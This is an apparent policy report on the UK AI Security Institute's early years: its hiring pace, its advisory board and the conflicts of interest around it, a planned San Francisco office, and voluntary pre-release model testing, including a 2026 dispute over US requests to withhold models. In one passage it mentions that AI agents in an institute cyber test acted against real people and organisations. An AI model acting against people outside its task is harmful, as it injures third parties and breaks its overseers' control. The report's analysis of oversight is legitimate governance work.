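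The taskforce did little technical hiring in its first 55 days, while ministers looked for a chair. When Hogarth arrived, DSIT's only frontier AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. The taskforce then moved quickly, demonstrating its early research at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November. The next day ministers turned it into an institute, a change the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

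The exact date of the first pre-deployment test is not public. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates its first evaluations of any kind to November 2023. The institute had started testing unreleased models by 5 February 2024, less than ten months after the first funding, whereas ARIA took 23 months to open.

The public had to wait longer for results, and the first ones the institute published, in May 2024, covered five models that people were already using. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that the institute had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). The first full report on a pre-deployment test came out that November and covered an upgraded version of the same model, which the British and American institutes had tested together. Anthropic had released the upgrade on 22 October, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation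 of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The public therefore got the findings 28 days after the release, though governments may have had them before it.

By 2026 the institute could publish much faster. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. Six days later the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute thought the attack would take a person 20 hours.

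The work probably began before the announcement, so the six days don't show how long the test took. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute had early access to the model. Comparing the six days directly with the 28 days of 2024 is also unfair, because the earlier report covered several kinds of risk and two governments had to agree on it.

Even so, six days is fast, probably mostly because the institute was prepared. It had been running cyber tests since 2023 and had already put other models through the same simulated attack, so it could compare Mythos with them at once. Its speed here seems to owe more to three years of experience than to the lack of history that is supposed to make startups quick.

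### Why it was fast

Being a directorate of DSIT helped at the beginning, because the taskforce had the department's payroll and lawyers from its first day and did not need an Act of Parliament. But the organisation remained a directorate from 2023 to 2026 while its pace of hiring changed a great deal, so its status cannot fully explain how quickly it hired.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The measure is odd because one veteran counts for as much as several younger people who may do more of the work, but he applied it consistently. The total rose from 3 years to 50 in his first 11 weeks, or about four a week, and then to 150 in the seven weeks before the summit, or about 14 a week. Between November and January it rose only to 168, or between one and two a week.

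The slowdown looks very much like the effect of a deadline passing. The summit's fixed date had given researchers a reason to join immediately and had pushed officials to approve things quickly. Other factors may also have contributed. Some early recruits left, the most willing people had already joined, and Hogarth described the months after the summit as a time to consolidate.

Rishi Sunak's support also mattered, especially for things that no legal form could provide. He released Oliver Ilott from a senior job in Downing Street to run the taskforce. The leading AI companies promised early access to their models after their chief executives met him. Downing Street's data science team helped supply computing power. Without the prime minister's interest, a directorate with the same payroll and lawyers might have had no models to test.

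The effect of money is harder to isolate. The £100 million made the offer to recruits credible and later paid for the allowances, but it had been available for 55 days before serious hiring began. The American centre expected only about $10 million in 2026 and is much smaller. It also has a different legal form and answers to different political leaders, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of these factors explains the difference in size.

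Hiring appears to have sped up in the institute's second year. It grew from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to a technical team of about 100 by August 2025, or roughly one new person a week, compared with about one a fortnight between February and May 2024. The two counts may not cover quite the same jobs, but hiring evidently did not depend on the Bletchley deadline or on Sunak, who left office in July 2024. Two plausible causes are the Commission's new approvals, which began that year, and the institute's growing reputation among researchers.

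The best way to separate these causes would be to compare the institute with the other organisations that now use class approvals. If they hire specialists just as fast without a summit or a prime minister's attention, the recruitment rules explain much of the institute's speed. If they are still slow, political backing or higher pay probably matters more, and comparing teams with similar salaries would help to tell which. Testing the effect of the legal form would require an independent laboratory with similar money, access to models and support from ministers, and Britain has none. The Commission already receives regular reports on the institute's exceptions, so it could start by publishing how many days each organisation takes from application to first day at work.

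## Taking outside advice: the advisory board and its limits

In September 2023, eleven weeks after Ian Hogarth arrived as chair, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced an expert advisory board. The board was meant to provide advice from people the unit could not hire, such as the director of GCHQ or a professor with his own laboratory in Montreal. It quickly gave the new unit good connections, but there is no public evidence that it has ever stopped the unit from doing anything.

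### Governing and advising

A governing board runs an organisation. It usually appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the plans and budget, and signs off the accounts. An advisory board gives opinions, which the people in charge may ignore.

ARIA's governing board includes Kate Bingham, who led the Vaccine Taskforce, and the government's chief scientific adviser, according to ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026). The chair and chief executive answered 73 questions from MPs at a single hearing (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

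A committee can also have power over one kind of decision. DSIT's Sovereign AI Fund has an investment committee that can approve individual investments up to a set limit, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. The committee reports monthly to the board of a government-owned company.

The institute's advisory board has no known power over its decisions. Viscount Camrose, then a DSIT minister, said in May 2024 that the institute "reports directly to the Secretary of State", in an answer that Westminster Brief reproduces. The institute could have gone ahead with a testing plan even if every board member had thought it was a mistake. As a directorate, it could not have had a board with legal control. Ministers could have promised to consult the advisory board before certain decisions or to publish its objections, but they do not appear to have done so.

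### The first members

The Frontier AI Taskforce named seven people:

| Member | Main posts in September 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal, scientific director of the research institute Mila | AI research |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, formerly at OpenAI | AI safety |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser | National security |
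| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ | Intelligence |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security | Technology and security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor, chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | Medicine |
| Matt Clifford, vice-chair | Chair of ARIA, co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First | Investment |

By May 2024 the institute was calling this the External Advisory Board, a name that overstated its independence from government. Three of the seven members were serving national security officials, and Clifford was representing the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley Park summit. Only the two AI researchers and the doctor had no government post.

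The officials were still useful, because GCHQ's director could help the new unit get the secret information some of its tests required. The taskforce wanted Stokes-Lampard because she could speak about AI in everyday medical care. The board had nobody from a consumer group, trade union or civil liberties organisation, although the early tests were supposed to cover harm to society.

Some advisers also had ties to the organisations the taskforce was paying or working with. ARC Evals, one of the taskforce's first partners, was a project of the centre that Christiano had co-founded. Such ties were hard to avoid in so small a field, but they left the board poorly placed to judge whether the taskforce had chosen its partners well.

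Hogarth seems to have seen the board mainly as a source of help. In AISI's fourth progress report, he listed it among the things the institute had built in its first year, alongside the research team, and thanked the members for their support. He named Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins, and said there were others.

### Who is on the board now

The board's current membership is not public, and the board may no longer meet. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute no longer mentioned the board on its leadership web page, though the government does not appear to have announced that the board had closed.

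Clifford's membership is the easiest to trace, but it is unclear whether he is still on the board. In February 2025 DSIT listed his membership as "ongoing". ARIA's register still listed him as vice-chair of the advisory board in January 2026, but the entry may have been out of date, because the register also listed him as the prime minister's adviser, a job he had left the previous July. London Tech Week's undated speaker biography, *Matt Clifford CBE*, also calls him vice-chair.

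DSIT's register of Clifford's interests describes him in one place as a member of the advisory board and in another as vice-chair of the institute. The Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's appointment as vice-chair three weeks after Clifford's move to Anthropic became public. The post may therefore have existed before her appointment, but it is unclear whether she replaced him.

### What the public can see of its work

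The government does not appear to have published the board's terms of reference, meeting dates, minutes or a register covering all its members. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the board met, whether it saw test results before ministers did, or whether anyone consulted it in 2026 after AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A group that discusses unreleased models with the head of GCHQ cannot publish full minutes. But that does not explain why a list of members and their interests should be secret, and other advisory bodies publish one:

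- The Technology Advisory Panel (2025) advises the watchdog that oversees the intelligence agencies' surveillance powers. One member's entry lists paid or unpaid advisory roles at two security technology companies.
- The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council (2026) includes a senior Microsoft executive. Her entry notes that Microsoft supplies the government and that she takes no part in commercial negotiations.
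- The UK government publishes the interests of the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister.

These bodies also only advise, so the institute's board can't be exempt merely because it has no power. Advisers' conflicts of interest come as much from what they learn as from what they decide. An adviser who meets the institute's leaders may learn which models worry them, which companies are cooperating and what ministers plan to do next. An AI company or an investor would find that information valuable.

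### Advice on grants and reports

The institute has other advisers with narrower jobs. Andrea Lincoln, Bengio, Zico Kolter and Shafi Goldwasser are among those advising its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on alignment. The project offers grants of up to £1 million and computing worth up to £5 million, according to the announcement quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025).

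The institute says this board guides the project, but the announcement does not specify whether the board chooses the winning applications or only comments on the research topics. A panel that ranks applications effectively decides how to spend public money, even if an official signs the grants, so its members need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than people who suggest topics.

Much more is public about the panel for the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report, which surveys the evidence, and the institute provided the secretariat for its first edition. The panel consisted of nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and the UK government listed them in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They advised Bengio on the content and promoted the findings at home, but they had no say over the institute's tests. The UK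 government also published the panel's principles and procedures in its *International AI Safety Report*.

In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also suggested a panel of experts from many countries and disciplines to help assess risks and test models by attacking them. It listed the panel as one of several possibilities and did not commit to it.

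Individuals also advise the institute. ARIA's register lists David Dalrymple, an ARIA programme director, as an unpaid adviser to the institute, and Geoffrey Irving has said he will keep advising it from his new organisation. An informal adviser can answer a technical question in an afternoon, which is often what researchers need, but outsiders will find it harder to know that the conversation took place.

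The same few people appear repeatedly. Bengio has advised the institute and its grant programme, and has chaired the international report. He also became scientific director of Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that Dalrymple leads, as Leonard reported in *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio joins UK's Safeguarded AI programme*. Clifford chaired ARIA at the time. Bengio is an obvious choice for each role, and his career does not depend on the British government. But the institute probably gets fewer independent opinions than the number of its panels suggests.

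### Matt Clifford's several jobs

Clifford helped create the institute that he later advised. After advising on the taskforce in its first weeks, he helped organise the Bletchley Park summit. He had been ARIA's first chair since July 2022. Under Labour he led the review behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan for getting economic benefits from AI. He also spent about half of 2025 as Keir Starmer's adviser.

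He was also an active investor in technology companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published his interests in October 2024, in *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024), 11 months after the date it gives for when he joined the board. It published them because he was a direct appointee, meaning a minister had chosen him without an open competition.

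The fuller register, DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, updated in February 2025, lists about 40 direct shareholdings. Under its conditions for his job as Starmer's adviser, he could make no new investments in AI, had to stay out of procurement decisions, and had to try to sell his shares in the AI company Faculty for no more than they were worth when he signed. The register contains no separate conditions for his seat on the institute's board. Officials had considered whether that seat conflicted with his work for Starmer and did not expect it to. They published nothing about whether it conflicted with his investments.

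Clifford also had financial links to the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth. He had invested in a fund listed as Plural Platform and held shares in Phasecraft, a quantum software company. Hogarth was a partner at Plural and the chair of Phasecraft, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both men declared these interests, and such ties are common among British technology investors, but Clifford's investment in Hogarth's fund made him a less than ideal person to tell Hogarth he was wrong.

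The published register was incomplete. Democracy for Sale reported in *Revealed* that it had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a list showing that Clifford had interests in nearly 500 technology companies, 449 of them through Entrepreneur First. The same outlet reported in *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* that other interests were missing from the register. DSIT replied that he had declared everything relevant to the ministry. If so, officials could manage his conflicts, but the public could not check how well they did so.

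### The Anthropic appointment

On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. He would deal with governments outside North America, including Britain's, and he planned to remain chair of ARIA. ARIA held a commercial licence for Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that Clifford had played no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA.

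Two days later Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan and called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how ministers had protected confidence in ARIA's independence, what assessment they had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

Clifford's resignation from ARIA became public on 7 September. He said he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

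Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. In August they agreed with the interim permanent secretary that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company. After he resigned, ministers asked him to stay until 6 November while they looked for a successor. They added stricter conditions for those two months, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and fortnightly reports to the ministry.

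McDonald answered most of Onwurah's questions, though he described the assessment in his letter without publishing it there. He did not answer her question about whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to resolve, but he asked officials to consider stronger procedures.

Neither letter mentions Clifford's seat on the institute's advisory board. That omission matters more than anything in the letters, because the institute examines unreleased models from both Anthropic and its competitors. Clifford may have left the board well before he took the job, and there is no sign that he received anything confidential from the institute afterwards. But the date he left is not public, so MPs could not easily have known whether there was a conflict of interest to ask about.

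At ARIA, officials had privately reviewed the arrangement and concluded that recusal was enough, but it ended five days after it became public. Clifford's post was well known, ARIA had a published register and a committee of MPs watching it, and people could object as soon as they heard about his new job. An adviser to the institute could do the same with much less chance of being noticed.

The rules for people leaving government might have provided another check. The taskforce promised in 2023 that all its appointments would follow the standard rules on later jobs. When Lord Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff, went to Anthropic, the official committee that vets such moves set conditions. The UK government's *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic* lists them, including the usual ban on lobbying the British government for two years after leaving. It is unclear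 whether anyone set similar conditions for Clifford, or whether the taskforce's promise covered unpaid advisers.

### How to tell whether a board constrains anyone

The best evidence that the board has influence is a decision that changed because of its advice, such as a test the institute postponed or a partner it dropped. Without an example, a reader can look for a written duty on the head of the organisation to consult the board before certain decisions, or to give reasons for rejecting its advice. Ministers have a similar duty to respond to the Climate Change Committee.

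It also matters who chooses the members and who can remove them. Advisers whom the chair picks and can quietly stop inviting are unlikely to restrain him for long. They have more influence if they are free to publish their disagreement, or at least to resign and explain why. A register of their interests should include dates, since ARIA's still listed a job that Clifford had left months earlier.

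The institute's board passes none of these tests on the public record, although it may have done better in private. Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the board's terms of reference, current members and meeting dates. Officials could refuse to release discussions of secret tests, but would find it much harder to justify withholding a list of dates.

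## Opening an office in San Francisco

On 20 May 2024 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced that the institute would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer. The government does not appear to have announced since that the office opened, or said who ran it or how many people worked there. Two and a half years later, the institute's careers page listed desks in seven cities, all in Britain. The office most likely never opened, or never became the research branch that ministers described.

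### What ministers announced

Ministers said the office would recruit technical talent from the Bay Area, deal with the largest AI companies, and strengthen the partnership with the United States, according to the press release reproduced in SystemTek's *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024). In AISI's fourth progress report, Ian Hogarth put cooperation with the American government first, saying the office would let the institute "work hand in glove with the US" and hire on both sides of the Atlantic. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* also mentioned contact with the wider research community.

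A research director was to lead a first team of technical staff in San Francisco, while London would remain the headquarters and keep growing. Ministers did not publish a budget or a target team size, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that they had not specified which jobs they would fill. Vacancies in London were already open, and Hogarth wrote that those in San Francisco would open soon.

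The announcement came on the eve of an AI summit in Seoul and two days before Rishi Sunak called a general election. The office was due to open that summer, but Labour won the election on 4 July, so for most of the summer the ministers in charge were not the ones who had decided to open it.

### Whether it opened

In March 2026, 22 months after the announcement, the institute's notice still read "We are opening an office in San Francisco!" This is weak evidence that the office had not opened, because organisations rarely update old news items.

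A research director was supposed to lead the San Francisco team, but AISI's August 2025 advertisement for a research director required at least three days a week in London. Its June 2026 advertisement for a director did not mention an overseas office, though a candidate would surely want to know about a team eight time zones away that worked under Californian employment law. By November, AISI's careers page listed London as the main office, with the option of working in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol. It offered only "occasional remote work abroad".

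None of this rules out one or two people working from a desk in San Francisco, perhaps on secondment. The government has not explained what became of the plan. The change of ministers, the cost or trouble in Washington may have ended it. Tech Brew (2025), following a report by Axios, wrote in February 2025 that the Trump administration was about to make deep cuts at the American institute, the office's main intended partner. An MP could settle most of this with a written question asking for the opening date, the number of staff and the money spent.

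### The case for being near the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs less than an hour's drive to the south. A tester who lives nearby can meet the people who trained a model and hear early about what they plan to release. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices. In its press release, the government itself described the largest AI companies as having headquarters in both cities.

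Recruitment gave the institute a better reason to open an office in San Francisco. Some researchers have families, mortgages or partners' careers in California and will not leave for any job in London. Ministers did not estimate how many. The institute recruited without them, roughly tripling its technical team in the 15 months after the announcement. In May 2026, The Star reported that its London staff included former employees of OpenAI and Google. But this evidence covers only the people who joined, and nobody outside the institute would know if the best candidates for a post had refused to move.

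Testing before release also depends on quick answers from developers. A company may give testers only a short time with a model, and the connection may fail or a safeguard may behave strangely. London is usually eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so if a tester in London gets stuck at ten in the morning, the engineer who could help will probably not be at work until five in the afternoon, London time. The tester can lose most of a day in a test that lasts a week or two. A colleague in California could get an answer during American office hours and have it ready for London the next morning.

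The institute has evidently coped with the delay. It was testing unreleased models before a San Francisco office could have been ready, and it still runs this work from London. *Misuse Red Team*, an institute job notice with a deadline of 30 September 2026, advertised a London post in an organisation that works with AI developers around the world. In June 2026 the institute had also advertised a London post for a chief research officer, who represents the British government directly to the AI companies. An office in San Francisco might have made the tests faster or more thorough, but the institute has not published how long its testers wait for developers to reply, so outsiders cannot tell how much time it would have saved.

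### What it takes to employ people in California

As a directorate, the institute could not have rented an office or hired anyone in California in its own name. The British consulate general in San Francisco was the obvious host. The Foreign Office houses staff from other ministries in its embassies and consulates and charges those ministries for space and services. The Foreign Office already had science officers in the Bay Area through the Science and Innovation Network, which it funded jointly with DSIT.

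A ministry can staff such an office by posting civil servants from London or by hiring people locally. Posted civil servants keep their British contracts, receive allowances for living abroad and enter on visas for foreign officials. Local recruits are hired on American terms and under American employment law, and normally need to have the right to work in the United States already. Americans who work for a foreign government in the United States must also pay the employer's share of social security tax as well as their own, so they keep less of a given salary than they would at a company.

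Security clearance is harder to arrange than payroll. British vetting usually requires recent residence in Britain, so an American researcher who had never lived there would usually not qualify. Most of the people the office was meant to recruit therefore could not have seen secret material. Officials posted from London could bring their clearances with them, but they would not add to the institute's staff.

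This would have limited what the office could do. Consulates have secure rooms and communications that an ordinary rented office near the companies would lack, but staff without the necessary clearance could not have entered those rooms. Tests that draw on weapons secrets would have had to stay in London. A locally hired team could still have written testing software, looked for ways around models' safeguards and kept in touch with developers, which is useful work but narrower than the job in London.

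Pay would have been a problem too. The institute pays far less than AI companies do, and in San Francisco those companies would have been recruiting nearby. The institute could have paid more there, as it does for a few senior posts in London, but it would then have had to explain to its London researchers why colleagues doing the same work earned more.

### Objections

The most obvious worry is that testers who live among the companies' employees will start to think like them. They would have friends and landlords in common, and the testers would quite possibly go on to work for the same companies. The new office was unlikely to reassure the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, which had criticised the whole system of voluntary testing three days before the announcement. According to Computer Weekly, evaluators had told the research body that current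 practices suited companies better than the public or regulators.

But distance offers little protection. The institute already hires from the companies it tests, and one of the largest is a short journey from its London office. Testers who rarely talk to developers may also miss things that anyone inside the company would know. The danger is smaller if staff rotate back to London every couple of years than if the local team is permanent, and it would be smaller still if managers in London decided what each report concluded.

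Cost is a weaker objection. Ten researchers at an illustrative salary of $300,000 each would have cost the institute roughly £2.2 million a year, about 3% of its current annual funding. Rent, allowances and the Foreign Office's charges would have added to that. The institute could have justified the expense if the office brought in people or access it could not get otherwise. Even then, a new government looking for savings might have struggled to defend paying British officials high salaries in California.

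The office could also have weakened the American institute, the partner it was supposed to help, by drawing away its staff. The British office had more money, and both institutes hired from the same small group of researchers. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, lists evaluations and basic safety research among the work of both.

An agreement the two governments signed in April 2024 partly addressed the concern that a British office would recruit the American institute's staff. It covered shared research, safety evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. A British researcher in San Francisco could have worked on joint tests, and the two institutes published one that November. The threatened cuts of February 2025 also weakened the objection, because an American institute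 that was losing staff would have had less reason to fear British recruiters, and some of the people it let go might have wanted a job. But it would also have been a less useful partner, which weakened one of the main reasons for opening the office.

Later events have supported the objection about American politics more than any other. Foreign officials work in the United States with the consent of its government, which can withdraw its acceptance of consular staff without giving a reason. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that when the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to hold back new models from the institute, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.1. British staff in San Francisco would have been close to companies that could not share their new models with them.

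A counterargument is that the institute was exposed wherever its testers sat, because the White House put pressure on the companies. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models the institute could test again in October. DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so even a laboratory in the institute's own city was affected. Friends at the companies might have warned the institute earlier, but an office in San Francisco could not have negotiated with the White House. The British embassy in Washington was much better placed to do that.

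An office in San Francisco could also have affected the institute's reputation abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute can act as an honest broker on technical questions partly because neither AI superpower created it. A large California office, staffed mainly by Americans and working mostly with American companies, might have made that advantage harder to claim, though a small one would not have destroyed it.

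### Denmark and the European Union

Other governments have run offices in the Bay Area for years, but for different work. In 2017 Denmark appointed a diplomat, Casper Klynge, as the world's first technology ambassador. He worked from Silicon Valley with a small team and represented Denmark to technology companies much as an ordinary ambassador represents it to a foreign state. In 2020 he left to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe, and Denmark appointed a successor. His move is an example of a risk that critics see in such outposts, which is that officials will leave to work for the companies they deal with.

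The European Union opened its San Francisco office in September 2022 under Gerard de Graaf, a European Commission official who had worked on the EU's new laws for online platforms. The office answers to the EU's delegation in Washington. It explains European rules to technology companies and keeps Brussels informed about the industry. Companies have good reason to talk to the office because the Commission can fine them heavily for breaking those rules. The British institute has no comparable rules to enforce and would have had to rely on being useful to the developers.

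The Danish and European offices do diplomatic work, so they fit well within a diplomatic network. A few officials with ordinary diplomatic clearances can do this work without being paid as much as AI researchers, and they can send home anything that requires a laboratory. Britain already had a similar post, having appointed a technology envoy to the United States in 2020 who was also its consul general in San Francisco. In 2024 ministers announced something more ambitious, a branch of a government laboratory in another country, and the Danish and European offices offer little guidance on how to run one.

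If the institute still wants a presence in the Bay Area, it could start by posting two or three of its London researchers to the consulate for a couple of years. They would already have their clearances and could deal with developers during Californian working hours. This would not solve the recruitment problem, but the institute could learn how much the time difference hinders its work, and could bring the researchers home if the effect was very small.

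## Getting companies to cooperate without legal powers

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Since 2024, the leading American companies have usually agreed, but in September 2026 Anthropic launched its most powerful model without letting the institute test it first.

### What the companies promised

The institute's access to companies' models rests on promises that no court could enforce. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies and governments agreed that governments should take part in testing models before and after release.

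Six months later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they agreed to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. They named as possible evaluators independent experts, a company's home government, and other bodies that government thought suitable. Britain is not the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, so the wording left room for the US government to decide who tested their models. This made little difference in 2024, when the American institute was willing to run joint tests with the British one.

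Ministers later signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, in February 2025, and OpenAI, that July. The memoranda are statements of intent rather than contracts, and they covered both work with the institute and the use of the companies' models in public services. A company hoping for government business has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government's testers, but ministers who want the company's investment also have a reason not to press it too hard.

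A test usually begins when the developer gives the institute's researchers access to a near-final version of the model, running on the developer's computers. Sometimes the developer also removes the safeguards, so that the researchers can also measure capabilities the safeguards would block. The researchers send their findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model. The developer can refuse to cooperate at any point, or offer a few days of testing when the researchers wanted a few weeks.

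### What a company gains

The most concrete benefit to companies is free security testing by highly skilled researchers. A company would much rather learn of a vulnerability privately from a government researcher than from a criminal after launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on voluntary work with the institute and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards.

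The institute can also offer companies secret knowledge they cannot buy, such as whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. It can draw on GCHQ in a way that no private testing firm can.

Closeness to the prime minister also helps the institute put pressure on companies. On the last weekend of November 2026, Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A chief executive who has refused to let the institute test a model can expect the subject to come up in such a call. This pressure works only on companies that care what a British prime minister thinks, and only while he is interested.

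Companies may also cooperate to show that a law is unnecessary. If voluntary testing works, ministers have less reason to spend parliamentary time making it compulsory. This motive is hard to prove because companies are unlikely to admit to it. If they do have it, the threat of legislation helped the institute secure their cooperation, and ministers weakened the institute's position slightly each time they delayed the bill.

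### Slow access in 2024, and the joint tests that followed

The first year was disappointing. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted the institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and how it would give feedback. In April Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the institute something close to access before release, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

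The institute had announced in February that it was already testing unreleased models. Both accounts can be true if it was working almost entirely with one company. Either way, companies were slow to keep their June 2023 promises of access. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its first test by the institute a year later, in June 2024.

The companies were not necessarily acting in bad faith. In June 2023 the taskforce had almost nobody who could have run a test. A developer also has to decide who may see the model, how to keep it from leaking, and what happens if the model is changed during testing. Developers have to do much of that work only once. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024, then published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December. Joint tests suited the companies because one exercise could satisfy two governments, including their own.

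In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. That is a much better record than in 2024, though "engaged with" is vaguer than "tested". The obvious measure of voluntary access is the share of important models the institute tested before release, and how long it tested them. Nobody outside government can calculate it, because ministers have declined to name the models the institute could not test.

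### The release of Mythos 5.1

In early September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave it only to approved American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra the same week, even though OpenAI itself rated the model's hacking abilities as "critical". The institute had therefore lost access to one company's strongest model, but had not yet lost access to models in general.

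Anthropic's public explanation, in its launch post, was that it was "co-ordinating with the US government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The company did not mention the institute or say what the US government had asked for. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

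Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official explained the request by saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) linked the request to the White House's growing worries about AI and cybersecurity.

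Anthropic had strong reasons to comply without a formal order. Over the summer the US government had banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos, because the Commerce Department was concerned that users could get round the model's guardrails. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

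It is unclear why the institute could still test Astra. American agencies may have finished testing Astra by then, or the White House may not yet have made the same request to OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment.

Stan reported that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. He could do little else, since the institute had no right to access the model and nothing to appeal against. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI.

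On 22 September, the day Burnham met Donald Trump at the United Nations, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. The institute could still examine Opus 5.5 after its launch, as any customer could, but too late to affect the release and without the special access that developers give to testers. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not selling that model to the public.

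The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. American developers could again share models with the institute without getting into trouble at home, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counting from the first report of the request to the report of its reversal. It lasted more than five weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

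British ministers did well to recover the access so quickly, but the episode revealed a weakness. Anthropic withheld the model because another government asked it to, and Britain had only goodwill and diplomacy to counter the request with. The problem had little to do with trust between the institute and the companies, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic acted out of doubt about the institute's competence or discretion.

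### The testing law that lapsed

Voluntary testing was meant to be temporary. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that understanding the risks was a first step that would inform the government's regulatory framework for AI. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then in opposition, told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one that would require companies to give the government their test data and explain what they were testing for.

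The bill he planned in office was milder, and it stalled in 2025 more because of Washington and copyright than because of testing. Ministers' answers to Parliament show roughly when their commitment to it weakened. In March 2025, when an MP asked about giving the institute powers over frontier models, safety testing and enforcement, DSIT minister Feryal Clark still promised legislation and a public consultation "in due course", according to Westminster Brief.

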